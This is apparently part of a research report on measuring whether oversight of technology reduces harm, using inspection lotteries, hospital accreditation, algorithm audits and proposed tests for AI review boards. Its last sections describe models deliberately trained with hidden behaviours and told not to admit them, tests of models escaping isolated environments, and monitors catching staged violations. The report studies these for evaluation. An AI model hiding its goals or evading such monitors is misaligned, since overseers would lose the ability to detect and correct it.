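A regulator who looks only at the average can also miss a serious danger in an unusual place. Suppose that construction zones make up 0.1 percent of a fleet's miles, and that its cars injure people there at ten times the average human rate. This would raise the fleet's overall rate only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, still 81 percent below the human rate.

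The low injury rate also does not show that a regulator or a safety board reduced harm. It is based on a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. To evaluate oversight, one would need to compare the cars under one kind of oversight with similar cars under another. Waymo's engineers might have built equally safe cars without outside pressure. The company has an internal process for approving new software, but the company's published rate mostly pools every version since the service began. To judge that process, an evaluator could compare the crash rates of successive versions, or use simulation to test the versions that the reviewers rejected.

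The department had imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, but cars still entered a closure in November, so the restrictions did not solve the problem, though they may have reduced it. If the cars passed four times as many construction zones in the autumn as in the spring and entered the same number, the rate per zone fell by three-quarters. Construction zones passed would measure exposure better than miles here, because a car can't enter a closure where there is none.

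The ban prevents further incursions by driverless Waymo cars on California's freeways, but its effect on total harm depends on how people travel instead. Suppose it shifts ten million miles to human drivers, who have one injury crash per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have had half as many. The ban would then cause five more injury crashes, which someone would have to weigh against the protection it gives construction workers. If Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, the ban would prevent injuries both to construction workers and to other people on the road. We can't tell which is true from the company's figures for city streets.

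### Chatbots have no equivalent of a mile

For a chatbot, exposure could mean users, conversations, messages or hours, and the choice can determine whether the harm rate rises or falls. If harmful events rise by 50 percent while users increase by 20 percent and conversations double, harm per user rises by 25 percent and harm per conversation falls by 25 percent. A company that chooses the measure after seeing the data can choose the one that makes its system look safer.

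The harm is also harder to define than an injury crash. Mengesha and colleagues chose to count conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They based their estimate on three kinds of data:

1. Estimates of how many Americans used chatbots each week.
2. OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
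3. OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly to such conversations. The researchers put this at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

They estimated roughly 2.4 million bad responses in 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 12 million in 2025. The total rose by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60 to 33 percent. Allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, they gave a 59 percent chance that exposure was rising and harm per conversation falling, and a 10 percent chance that both were rising. In the remaining 32 percent, the trend was too unclear to classify.

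The estimate is a useful attempt, but the fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, whose results the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. Those tests also used "challenging" conversations, so bad responses may be far less common in ordinary ones. The estimate doesn't show how many people hurt themselves because of a response, or how many a chatbot persuaded to seek help. An oversight body that demanded safer responses could cite the falling rate as evidence that developers had made a change, but not yet as evidence of fewer injuries.

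### Measures taken far from the harm

This gap between a system's output and what happens to people is common in research on AI ethics. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers that proposed ways to check whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Some measures covered more than one category: 57 percent assessed the model, 43 percent its output, and 25 percent how users interacted with the output. They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm that users later experienced.

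One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A lower score is probably better, but it does not measure how many people read the offensive sentences or how those people were affected. Only 27 percent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a board using the others would often have to decide for itself what score was acceptable.

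The review covered computing research, with database searches ending in August 2023, so it misses later work and companies' unpublished studies. The measures can still be useful, since a board can reasonably act on a sign of danger before anyone gets hurt, as California did with Waymo. But a board should not report better scores as reduced harm until someone has compared scores before release with complaints or injuries afterwards.

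### When nothing has happened yet

The worst harms from AI may be ones that have never occurred, so their count is zero. To find out how much a zero can rule out, suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of a disaster. The chance of no disasters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

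Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The same rule works for rare events per mile. Waymo's cars had no recorded crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three cities, which its safety page lists as a 100 percent reduction in each:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
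|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the absence of serious crashes is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, while in Austin the evidence is borderline. In Atlanta, the cars could be more dangerous than human drivers and still have had no serious crashes so far. For the same reason, Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, even with all its cities combined.

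For AI catastrophes the numbers are much less favourable. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and no model escapes its isolated environment, the chance of an escape could still be as high as 0.3 percent per test. Ten years without a catastrophe is compatible with a yearly risk of about 26 percent (the exact formula gives a lower figure than the shortcut when there are so few trials). An oversight body would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from that record alone that the yearly risk was below one in 1,000.

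Even these bounds are too optimistic if the trials are not independent. A thousand tests that share one configuration error are closer to a single trial of that configuration than to a thousand independent trials. A clean record with older models is also weak evidence about a new model with capabilities they lacked.

An evaluator therefore has to study events that are more common than catastrophes but could lead to one, such as a model getting past one of several barriers before another stops it. If models defeat the first barrier 50 times in 10,000 tests one year and 20 times in 10,000 similar tests the next, the developer has evidence of improvement without waiting for a disaster. Most records of these events would have to come from developers, because the public databases usually leave out events that a built-in safeguard contained.

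## Controlled studies of inspection, accreditation and algorithm audits

Researchers have tested some other kinds of oversight by comparing injuries or deaths between groups. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, because regulators used a lottery to choose some of the firms they inspected.

### Safety inspections chosen by lottery

Safety inspectors usually visit the firms they think are dangerous, so comparing those firms with the rest can be misleading. Suppose the firms they visit have 12 injuries a year per 100 workers and the rest have four. If inspections prevent a quarter of the injuries, the inspected firms will still have nine, and the inspections will seem to do harm. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size and industry, but not for tip-offs they don't know about. Such comparisons can therefore be highly inaccurate, as *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns.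 Choosing firms by lottery solves the problem because the inspected firms are then, on average, as dangerous as the others. If they later have fewer injuries, the only explanations are the inspections and chance.

California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in high-injury industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (8.3 to 51.3 percent). The researchers also looked for harm from the inspections, which studies of ethics boards rarely do, and found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

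The comparison group was not quite random, because the researchers did not have the list of firms that were in the lottery but not picked. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. Inspectors could also skip some of the firms picked in the lottery, and a skipped firm could have ended up in the comparison group. For these reasons, the U.S. Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate in its review of the paper. It still attributes at least part of the fall to the inspections, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

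The same researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to pick workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces, most of which had injury rates two to four times the national average. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being picked led to 3 percent fewer injuries that kept someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about 7 percent of the time.

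The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection. OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces it had picked, so the effect on the inspected workplaces was about 4 percent (3 ÷ 0.8), or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. Over the next three years, it also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces it had not picked. A rough correction for both gives about 5 percent (3 ÷ (0.80 − 0.24)), but any such correction is uncertain because the comparison group's inspections mostly came later.

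The published version of the study has a larger figure. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. The longer period and a different treatment of the comparison group's inspections probably explain much of the gap. Still, the same lottery has produced estimates that differ threefold. The smaller estimate comes from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, so it is the safer one to rely on. Even that would be good value for OSHA, which spent about $3,400 on an average inspection, or $4,250 for each injury avoided. (Employers' spending on repairs and new equipment would come on top.)

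A lottery can also show where oversight does the most good. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where they expected a visit to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have averted nearly as many.

Neither study measures deterrence, because firms in the comparison groups also knew they could be inspected. A firm may also improve after hearing about an inspection next door. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) examined whether inspections affect workplaces other than the one inspected. If inspections make those workplaces safer, the comparison group benefits too, and the measured effect is too small.

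These inspectors also examined workplaces that were already operating, so the results are better evidence for inspecting AI systems in use than for approving plans in advance, which is what research ethics boards do.

### Hospitals under two kinds of inspection

American hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must accept outside inspection. About three-quarters pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, and state agencies inspect the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using about 4.2 million admissions of people aged 65 and over. The study compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and poverty, and for each hospital's size and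 type.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 points (0.1 to 0.8) |
| Death within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmission within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.8 points (0.4 to 1.3) |
| Readmission within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
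| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 stars (0.1 to 0.3) |

Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong. Because they tested four main outcomes, they required a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05 ÷ 4), and the difference in deaths among medical patients had a p-value of 0.03. The best estimate is four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, or about 4 percent fewer, which is roughly the size of the effect in the federal inspection trial. Oversight may well have effects of this size, and they would be worthwhile.

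But hospitals chose who inspected them, and the accredited ones were more often large, urban teaching hospitals. If the adjustments missed some of their advantages, those advantages could explain the whole difference. Patients' ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals, though only about a third of patients answered the survey.

Even a perfect comparison of these two groups would not show whether inspection works, because every hospital was inspected, either by the state every year or by a private accreditor at least once every three years. Suppose 12 percent of patients would die without inspection and 10 percent die under either kind. Both kinds would then save two lives per 100 patients, but the difference between the groups would be zero, as it would be if neither kind saved anyone. A result like this can help a hospital choose an inspector, but it can't help a government decide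 whether to require one. A comparison of two AI auditors would have the same limitation.

In a reply defending accreditation, Pellegrini (2019) objects to the study's choice of outcomes, arguing that researchers should measure what accreditation is designed to improve. Pellegrini also reports that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification. The point about outcomes is fair if researchers choose them before seeing the results, but the count is less persuasive because it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. Some of the 15 compared hospitals that met accreditation standards well with hospitals that met them badly. A well-run hospital would probably meet the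 standards better and have a lower death rate even if the standards had no effect.

Following the same hospitals over time avoids that problem but makes it hard to separate the effect of accreditation from other changes during the same period. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation, but deaths may already have been falling as treatment improved. A comparison with similar hospitals that gained accreditation later could have shown how much of the fall would have happened anyway. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) similarly warns that outcomes can improve after an AI system's launch and still be worse than if the earlier trend had continued.

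### The face-analysis audit

The best-known test of an AI audit compared companies the audit had named with companies it had not. The audit, Gender Shades, was published in early 2018 and reported error rates for software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong most often about darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' software in August 2018, and also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

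All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4 percent, and Kairos's was 22.5 percent.

This is good evidence that the named companies changed their products, and the timing suggests that the publicity was at least part of the reason. It is weaker evidence of how much the audit achieved, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. If Amazon's error rate was 50 percent in early 2018, then Amazon, which was not named, improved about as much as the companies that were. If it was 31 percent all along, the audit probably made a large difference. The auditors also chose which companies to name. The retest used the same photographs, so a company could have improved its score on those faces more than it improved its product.

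A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm either, because customers may use better software more often. The harm from each error also depends on how the software is used. A police force that searches for the wrong person can do far more damage than a shop that shows someone the wrong advertisement. Raji and Buolamwini measured the software's error rates and did not follow anyone whose face it had analysed.

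Audits of this kind have also proved hard to repeat. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers tried to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations and found that audits started only a few days apart could give different results because the videos on the platform had changed. An evaluator who audits a platform before and after a new rule may therefore mistake ordinary changes in the videos for the effect of the rule. Testing the platform with and without the rule at the same time avoids this error.

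### Turning a safeguard on and off at Meta

A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads required Meta to bring the race and gender mix of the people who saw each ad closer to that of the people eligible to see it. Meta built a system that adjusts an advertiser's bids for different users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads. The researchers labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabelled. They used ads that weren't for housing, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads.

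The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested racial balance, half of the total, the ad without the system missed the target mix by more than 10 percentage points, while the ad with it came within 10. The researchers could not see Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average of the ads with the system on, which may have made those ads look closer to the target than they were. But the ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average and cost 12 percent more per person reached. For a hair-product ad that Meta otherwise showed mostly to Black women, the researchers compared reach by race and by gender in six pairs. In four of them, both groups saw the ad less.

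An evaluator who checked only the settlement's measure would have missed this loss. The measure counts how many times Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the measure would record a perfect balance. The outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance recalculates the measure from figures Meta supplies, gets no cost data and runs no test ads.

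Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair-product ad and found that the racial imbalance stayed above 10 points, close to the result without the system. Three repetitions of a single ad are not much evidence, but they suggest that the enforceable target mattered more than the technology.

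This study is the closest equivalent in recent AI research to the inspection lottery. It has a comparison group, and the researchers were independent of the company and looked for drawbacks as well as benefits. Its outcome is still only an indirect measure of harm, since nobody knows whether anyone found or missed a home because of the system.

### Ethics flags and recalled medical devices

Other recent studies follow AI projects or products over time but lack a clean comparison. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 papers that reviewers for ICLR, a leading AI conference, had flagged for ethical concerns, and that appeared elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn. In 217 papers, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they described it. Only 76, or 17 percent, had changed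 the relevant methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from data or adding a safety test.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. If AI teams behave the same way, an oversight body that records a change as adopted when a team agrees to it would overstate adoption.

The 17 percent may overstate the effect of the flags, because some of those authors might have made the changes anyway. A comparison with similar unflagged papers would show how many. The figure could also understate the effect, because 1,411 of the conference's 1,857 flagged papers that did not go ahead are missing from the sample. If one in ten of the missing papers came from a harmful project that its authors gave up because of the flag, that would be about 141 projects, nearly twice the 76 with visible changes.

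Studies of medical devices show how much an apparent benefit can depend on the analysis. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 FDA-cleared AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, probably many of the same ones, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one.

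After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices, most of the difference disappeared. For a typical device, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (95 percent interval 1.6 to 16.8) and 3.7 percent with one (1.2 to 12.7). These ranges largely overlap, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial benefit from requiring studies. Recalls are also hard to interpret as a measure of harm, because they can reflect both how dangerous a device was and whether somebody noticed and acted. A device that nobody monitors will rarely be recalled.

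### What made these tests possible

The inspection and hospital studies had hundreds or thousands of similar workplaces and hospitals to compare. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, too few for a statistical comparison of their safety committees. Researchers can instead compare many decisions within one company, as Imana and colleagues did with ads. They could also study the thousands of hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI, if they had a list of them.

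Such a list can be hard to get, as New York City shows. Since July 2023, a city law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit of how applicants of different races and sexes fare. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit. The others may have been complying, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits. They knew of no central register, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which destroys the record a before-and-after study needs. The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

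Weak enforcement would also make a study of the hiring law hard to interpret. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If hiring in New York turned out to be no fairer than elsewhere, audits might not work, or few employers might have done them. The law also sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

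The harms in the successful studies were common. If 0.8 injuries is 4 percent of a workplace's total over four years, that total is about 20, or five serious injuries a year. Serious harm was far rarer in Pfizer's early drug trials. Catastrophes from AI are too rare to study this way, but many everyday harms, such as a hiring tool's wrong rejections or a hospital system's false alarms, are probably common enough.

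In these studies, someone other than the overseen organisation often kept the records. The California study used workers' compensation claims, and Lam and colleagues used Medicare's data. The federal trial was weaker on this point because its injury data came from logs that employers fill in. An inspection may prompt an employer to record injuries more fully, which would hide part of the benefit. Hospitals that use AI already record deaths and readmissions, so the data for a similar study exist. Yet *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of the AI devices cleared in the United States were tested on patient outcomes. For chatbots, the developer holds most of the records, and few outsiders can check them.

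Finally, OSHA inspected some workplaces and not other, similar ones. It had too few inspectors to visit every dangerous workplace, so it could choose by lottery without withholding visits it had the capacity to make. An AI oversight body that examines every system in the same way has no comparison group, however good its records are. A body with more systems than it can examine closely could likewise use a lottery to choose some of them for close examination.

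## A design for testing AI oversight bodies on harm

A lottery can show whether review reduces harm, but if no effect appears, the lottery won't show why. The board may have missed the flaws, the developers may have ignored its advice, or their changes may not have worked. An evaluation is more useful if it also measures each of these steps.

Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, proposed something similar for research ethics committees. They wanted evaluators to check whether review makes studies less risky and whether researchers follow the committee's guidance. They also warned against relying on a comparison of injuries before and after a committee starts work, since injuries can rise because researchers have started studying more serious diseases.

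Some of the methods an AI version would need are in GAO's 2023 list of options for ethics boards, although GAO noted that few people had studied or adopted the options. Other methods are based on inferences from the evidence on inspections, audits and AI review boards.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The system reaches the board | Compares the board's caseload with a full inventory of systems | Inference from interviews with AI review boards |
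| The board notices the flaw | Sends it seeded cases, some flawed and some sound | Mock protocols, on GAO's list |
| The board judges real cases well | Has outsiders re-review past decisions | Adapted from peer audits, on GAO's list |
| The team follows the advice | Checks a log of recommendations | Oswald and colleagues; Coleman and Bouësseau |
| The change works | Brings live systems back and tests them | Return of live systems from Oswald and colleagues; the testing is an inference |
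| The board foresees harm | Scores its forecasts against later incidents | Inference |
| Fewer people come to harm | Introduces review in random order | Inference from workplace inspections and from Resnik's proposal for ethics boards |

### Seeded cases

To measure how well a board detects flaws, the evaluator writes files for invented AI systems and plants a flaw in some of them. One file might report an accuracy figure that a coding error has inflated, as happened with the violence-prediction model in the West Midlands. Another might describe a diagnostic tool whose developers never tested it on children. The evaluator also needs to prepare answers for the invented developers to give, because a good board will ask questions.

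The flaws should be fairly hard to spot. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that any competent ethics board should catch an obviously unethical study, so catching one says little about the quality of its decisions. Reviewers can miss most of the harder flaws. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and short training courses made little difference. The reviewers worked alone, so a board that pools its members' findings may do better.

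At least two experts should agree in advance on what is wrong with each case. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, for example, two experienced reviewers set the right answers on nine points for each of 119 reports of medical trials. Novices who used a checklist tool got 6.39 of the nine right on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. A board should get credit only if it identifies the planted flaw.

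The test also needs sound cases, which GAO's undercover test of ethics boards lacked. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, includes 15 papers without planted errors in each of two fields. A panel judges whether each objection to these papers is false, because a real paper may contain errors that nobody planted.

That benchmark also shows how much the definition of a false alarm matters. It reports the share of a system's objections that are false, not the share of sound papers that draw an objection. With a more structured prompt for reviewing machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 made nine false objections instead of 12, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the reported rate rose from 9 to 13 percent. An evaluator should publish the counts as well as the rate.

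### Re-reviewing past decisions

Seeded cases contain only the flaws that their writers thought of. To find others, the evaluator can draw a random sample of the board's past decisions and give the original files to independent reviewers, without telling them what the board decided or what happened afterwards. Reviewers who know that harm occurred will tend to think it was foreseeable. The sample should include plenty of approvals, since those will contain the flaws that the board missed.

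If reviewers find a serious missed flaw in four of 50 approvals, the best estimate is that 8 percent of the board's approvals have one, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 19 percent. A board that has approved 500 systems would then have about 40 to find and fix. At least two reviewers should read each file, and the evaluator should report how often they disagreed.

### Following the advice into use

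For each recommendation, the log should include the harm it is meant to prevent, how serious that harm is, what the team planned to do before it heard the advice, the team's answer, and the evidence that the change happened.

Giving a reason for each recommendation would also help. Police data scientists told Oswald and colleagues that the West Midlands committee's advice often came without an explanation, so they had to infer its concerns from the minutes and occasionally settled on the wrong one. If a team misunderstands the advice, an evaluator could record that the team refused it or made a useless change, when the real problem was poor communication. Oswald and colleagues also suggest a "precedent bank" of past projects, problems and solutions, which would let a committee see how similar advice had worked out.

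Somebody then has to check the change in the running system, preferably months later, because AI researchers often drop concessions once reviewers lose their leverage. Coleman and Bouësseau suggest that actors could pose as potential research participants to see how staff really ask for consent. Testers could similarly send invented applicants to a hiring tool before and after the change. For a tool that predicts illness, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same records and compare their mistakes.

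The board should review live systems again on fixed dates, and also after retraining, a supplier's update, a new use or a marked fall in performance. In the West Midlands, a rule like this would have sent the offender model back to the committee when its precision dropped. The evaluator should also count how often these reviews actually happen. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* similarly checks both whether ethics committees have a policy of inviting outside experts and how often they invite any.

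Returning systems would also give members feedback that they now seldom get. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, people described how they know they have done a good job. Of their 47 coded answers, 15 concerned feedback from researchers, regulators or colleagues, and only 5 concerned the outcomes of the research.

### Scoring forecasts

Before a system goes live, each board member could privately estimate the chance that it will cause a specified harm within a year, both as it stands and with the board's changes. After a year, the evaluator scores only the estimate for the version the team released. This avoids penalising a board that predicts a harm and then prevents it.

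A standard measure is the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

The score is the average squared difference between the board's forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose that five of 100 systems cause harm. A board that gave every system a 5 percent chance would score 0.0475. A second board might give ten systems a 30 percent chance and the other 90 a 2 percent chance. If three of the ten and two of the 90 cause harm, it scores 0.0406. Both boards predicted roughly the right total, but the second scored better because it identified which systems were more dangerous.

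An evaluator cannot use forecasts to test a board's decision to stop a system, because a stopped system has no outcome to compare with the forecast. The evaluator also has to look for incidents independently of the board, or the board could improve its score by not finding any.

### An illustrative example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital group's AI tools would cause 200 harmful incidents a year without review. In a test, the group's board flags 30 of 40 flawed cases and 12 of 60 sound ones. Its detection rate is 75 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 60 to 86) and its false alarm rate is 20 percent (about 12 to 32). Teams adopt 60 percent of the board's advice, and half of the adopted changes work.

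*incidents averted = 200 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 45*

The board averts 22.5 percent of the expected harm, before subtracting the cost of false alarms and delay. This calculation assumes that:

- every incident comes from a flawed system that reaches the board;
- real flaws are as easy to spot as the planted ones;
- harm is spread evenly over the flawed systems, so the quarter that the board misses would cause a quarter of the incidents;
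- teams are as likely to follow advice about dangerous flaws as about minor ones;
- a change that works prevents all the incidents from that system.

If a third of the harm came from systems that never reached the board, the total would fall from 45 to 30. The next table changes one of the other inputs at a time:

| Input | In the example | Other plausible values | Incidents averted |
|---|---|---|---|
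| Detection rate | 75% | 60% to 86%, the interval from the test | 36 to 52 |
| Advice adopted | 60% | 40%, if a third of the reported changes never happened | 30 |
| Changes that work | 50% | 30% to 70%, the interval if 10 of 20 checked changes worked | 27 to 63 |
| Share of harm from flaws the board detects | 75% | 25% to 95% | 15 to 57 |

The result depends most on how harm is distributed among the flawed systems. If the quarter that the board misses caused nearly all the incidents, the board would avert almost none, even with a detection rate of 75 percent. This could easily happen, because developers probably fix the obvious dangers themselves and leave the subtle ones for the board. The evaluator should therefore grade seeded cases by severity and calculate a separate detection rate for the most severe.

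Within its plausible range, the detection rate matters less than the share of changes that work. After a test of this size, the evaluator would learn more by checking 20 more changes than by writing 20 more cases.

If the board's yearly caseload resembles the test, it wrongly flags 12 sound tools a year. It then does more harm than good if the average false alarm causes more than 3.75 incidents (45 ÷ 12), for instance by delaying a tool that would have prevented them. A board that reviewed 400 sound tools a year would raise 80 false alarms, and its break-even point would be only about 0.56 incidents per false alarm (45 ÷ 80). Delays to tools that the board approves without objection would lower the break-even point further, while any deterrence would raise it.

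### A hospital with many tools

A hospital group with many AI tools can test the whole chain at once by introducing review in stages. If it has 60 tools and its new board can review five a month, it can set the order by lottery. Each month, the evaluator compares incidents per use between the tools already reviewed and those still waiting. Because both groups operate in the same month, a flu outbreak or a staff shortage affects them alike.

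The board should review the most dangerous tools first and leave them out of the comparison, then set the order of the rest by lottery among tools of similar risk. Staff may report more incidents after a review because it has made them more alert to problems, so the evaluator should use records that the review is less likely to affect, such as deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care.

One hospital group may still be too small. With the numbers from the example, the evaluator would expect about 100 incidents while tools were waiting and 77 or 78 after review. Chance alone would typically move that gap by about 13 in either direction, so the result could easily be inconclusive. The evaluator would need about three such groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, or more if incidents cluster in a few tools.

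*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for running and reporting trials that randomise people's access to AI. Trials that randomise review are a different kind, but they also need shared standards, because nobody will be able to combine the results if each hospital defines an incident differently.

### A police force with few tools

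Five AI tools are too few for a police force to learn much by comparing reviewed tools with unreviewed ones. Even testing detection would be slow, because the West Midlands committee would need two and a half years to review ten seeded cases at one per quarterly meeting. If it caught seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 40 to 89 percent.

Committees from several forces could instead work through the same cases on a special test day. If ten committees each reviewed ten cases and caught the flaw in 70 of the 100 reviews, the confidence interval for their average catch rate would narrow to roughly 60 to 78 percent. The test would show which flaws the committees all tend to miss, though it would reveal little about any one committee. The forces could also re-review each other's past decisions, so no committee depended only on its own few specialists.

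Although a force has few tools, each tool may make thousands of predictions. The force can run a new tool for several months without showing officers its predictions, and record whom it would have flagged. The evaluator can then apply the committee's changes to the same data and count how many wrong flags the changed tool would have avoided and how many real dangers it would have missed. This measures only the effect on predictions. To find out what happens to people, someone still has to follow a sample of flagged cases and see what officers did.

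### A developer whose worst harms are rare

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, a developer of advanced AI models has to rely on tests of detection and on near misses. Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm without another safeguard or luck.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have already built seeded cases of this kind. In *AuditBench*, they trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. They had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses about what was wrong. With ordinary chat access, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent.

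The agent's average success rate depends heavily on which flaws the testers planted and how. A tool called Petri slightly lowered the agent's overall success, to 30.9 percent, but with it the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. The best tool also worked much better on models trained on documents describing the flawed behaviour than on models trained on examples of it. A developer should therefore publish detection rates for each type of flaw.

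Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not pick out the important results. A safety committee could have the same problem. The evaluator should therefore test the whole process, from investigation to decision, by giving the committee a complete safety file on a model with a planted flaw and seeing whether it holds the model back.

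An evaluator needs to know what share of near misses the monitors catch to interpret a count of them, and can estimate that share by staging harmless violations. If the monitors catch 40 of 50 staged violations and record 80 real ones, the true number of real violations is probably about 100, provided that staged and real violations are equally easy to catch.

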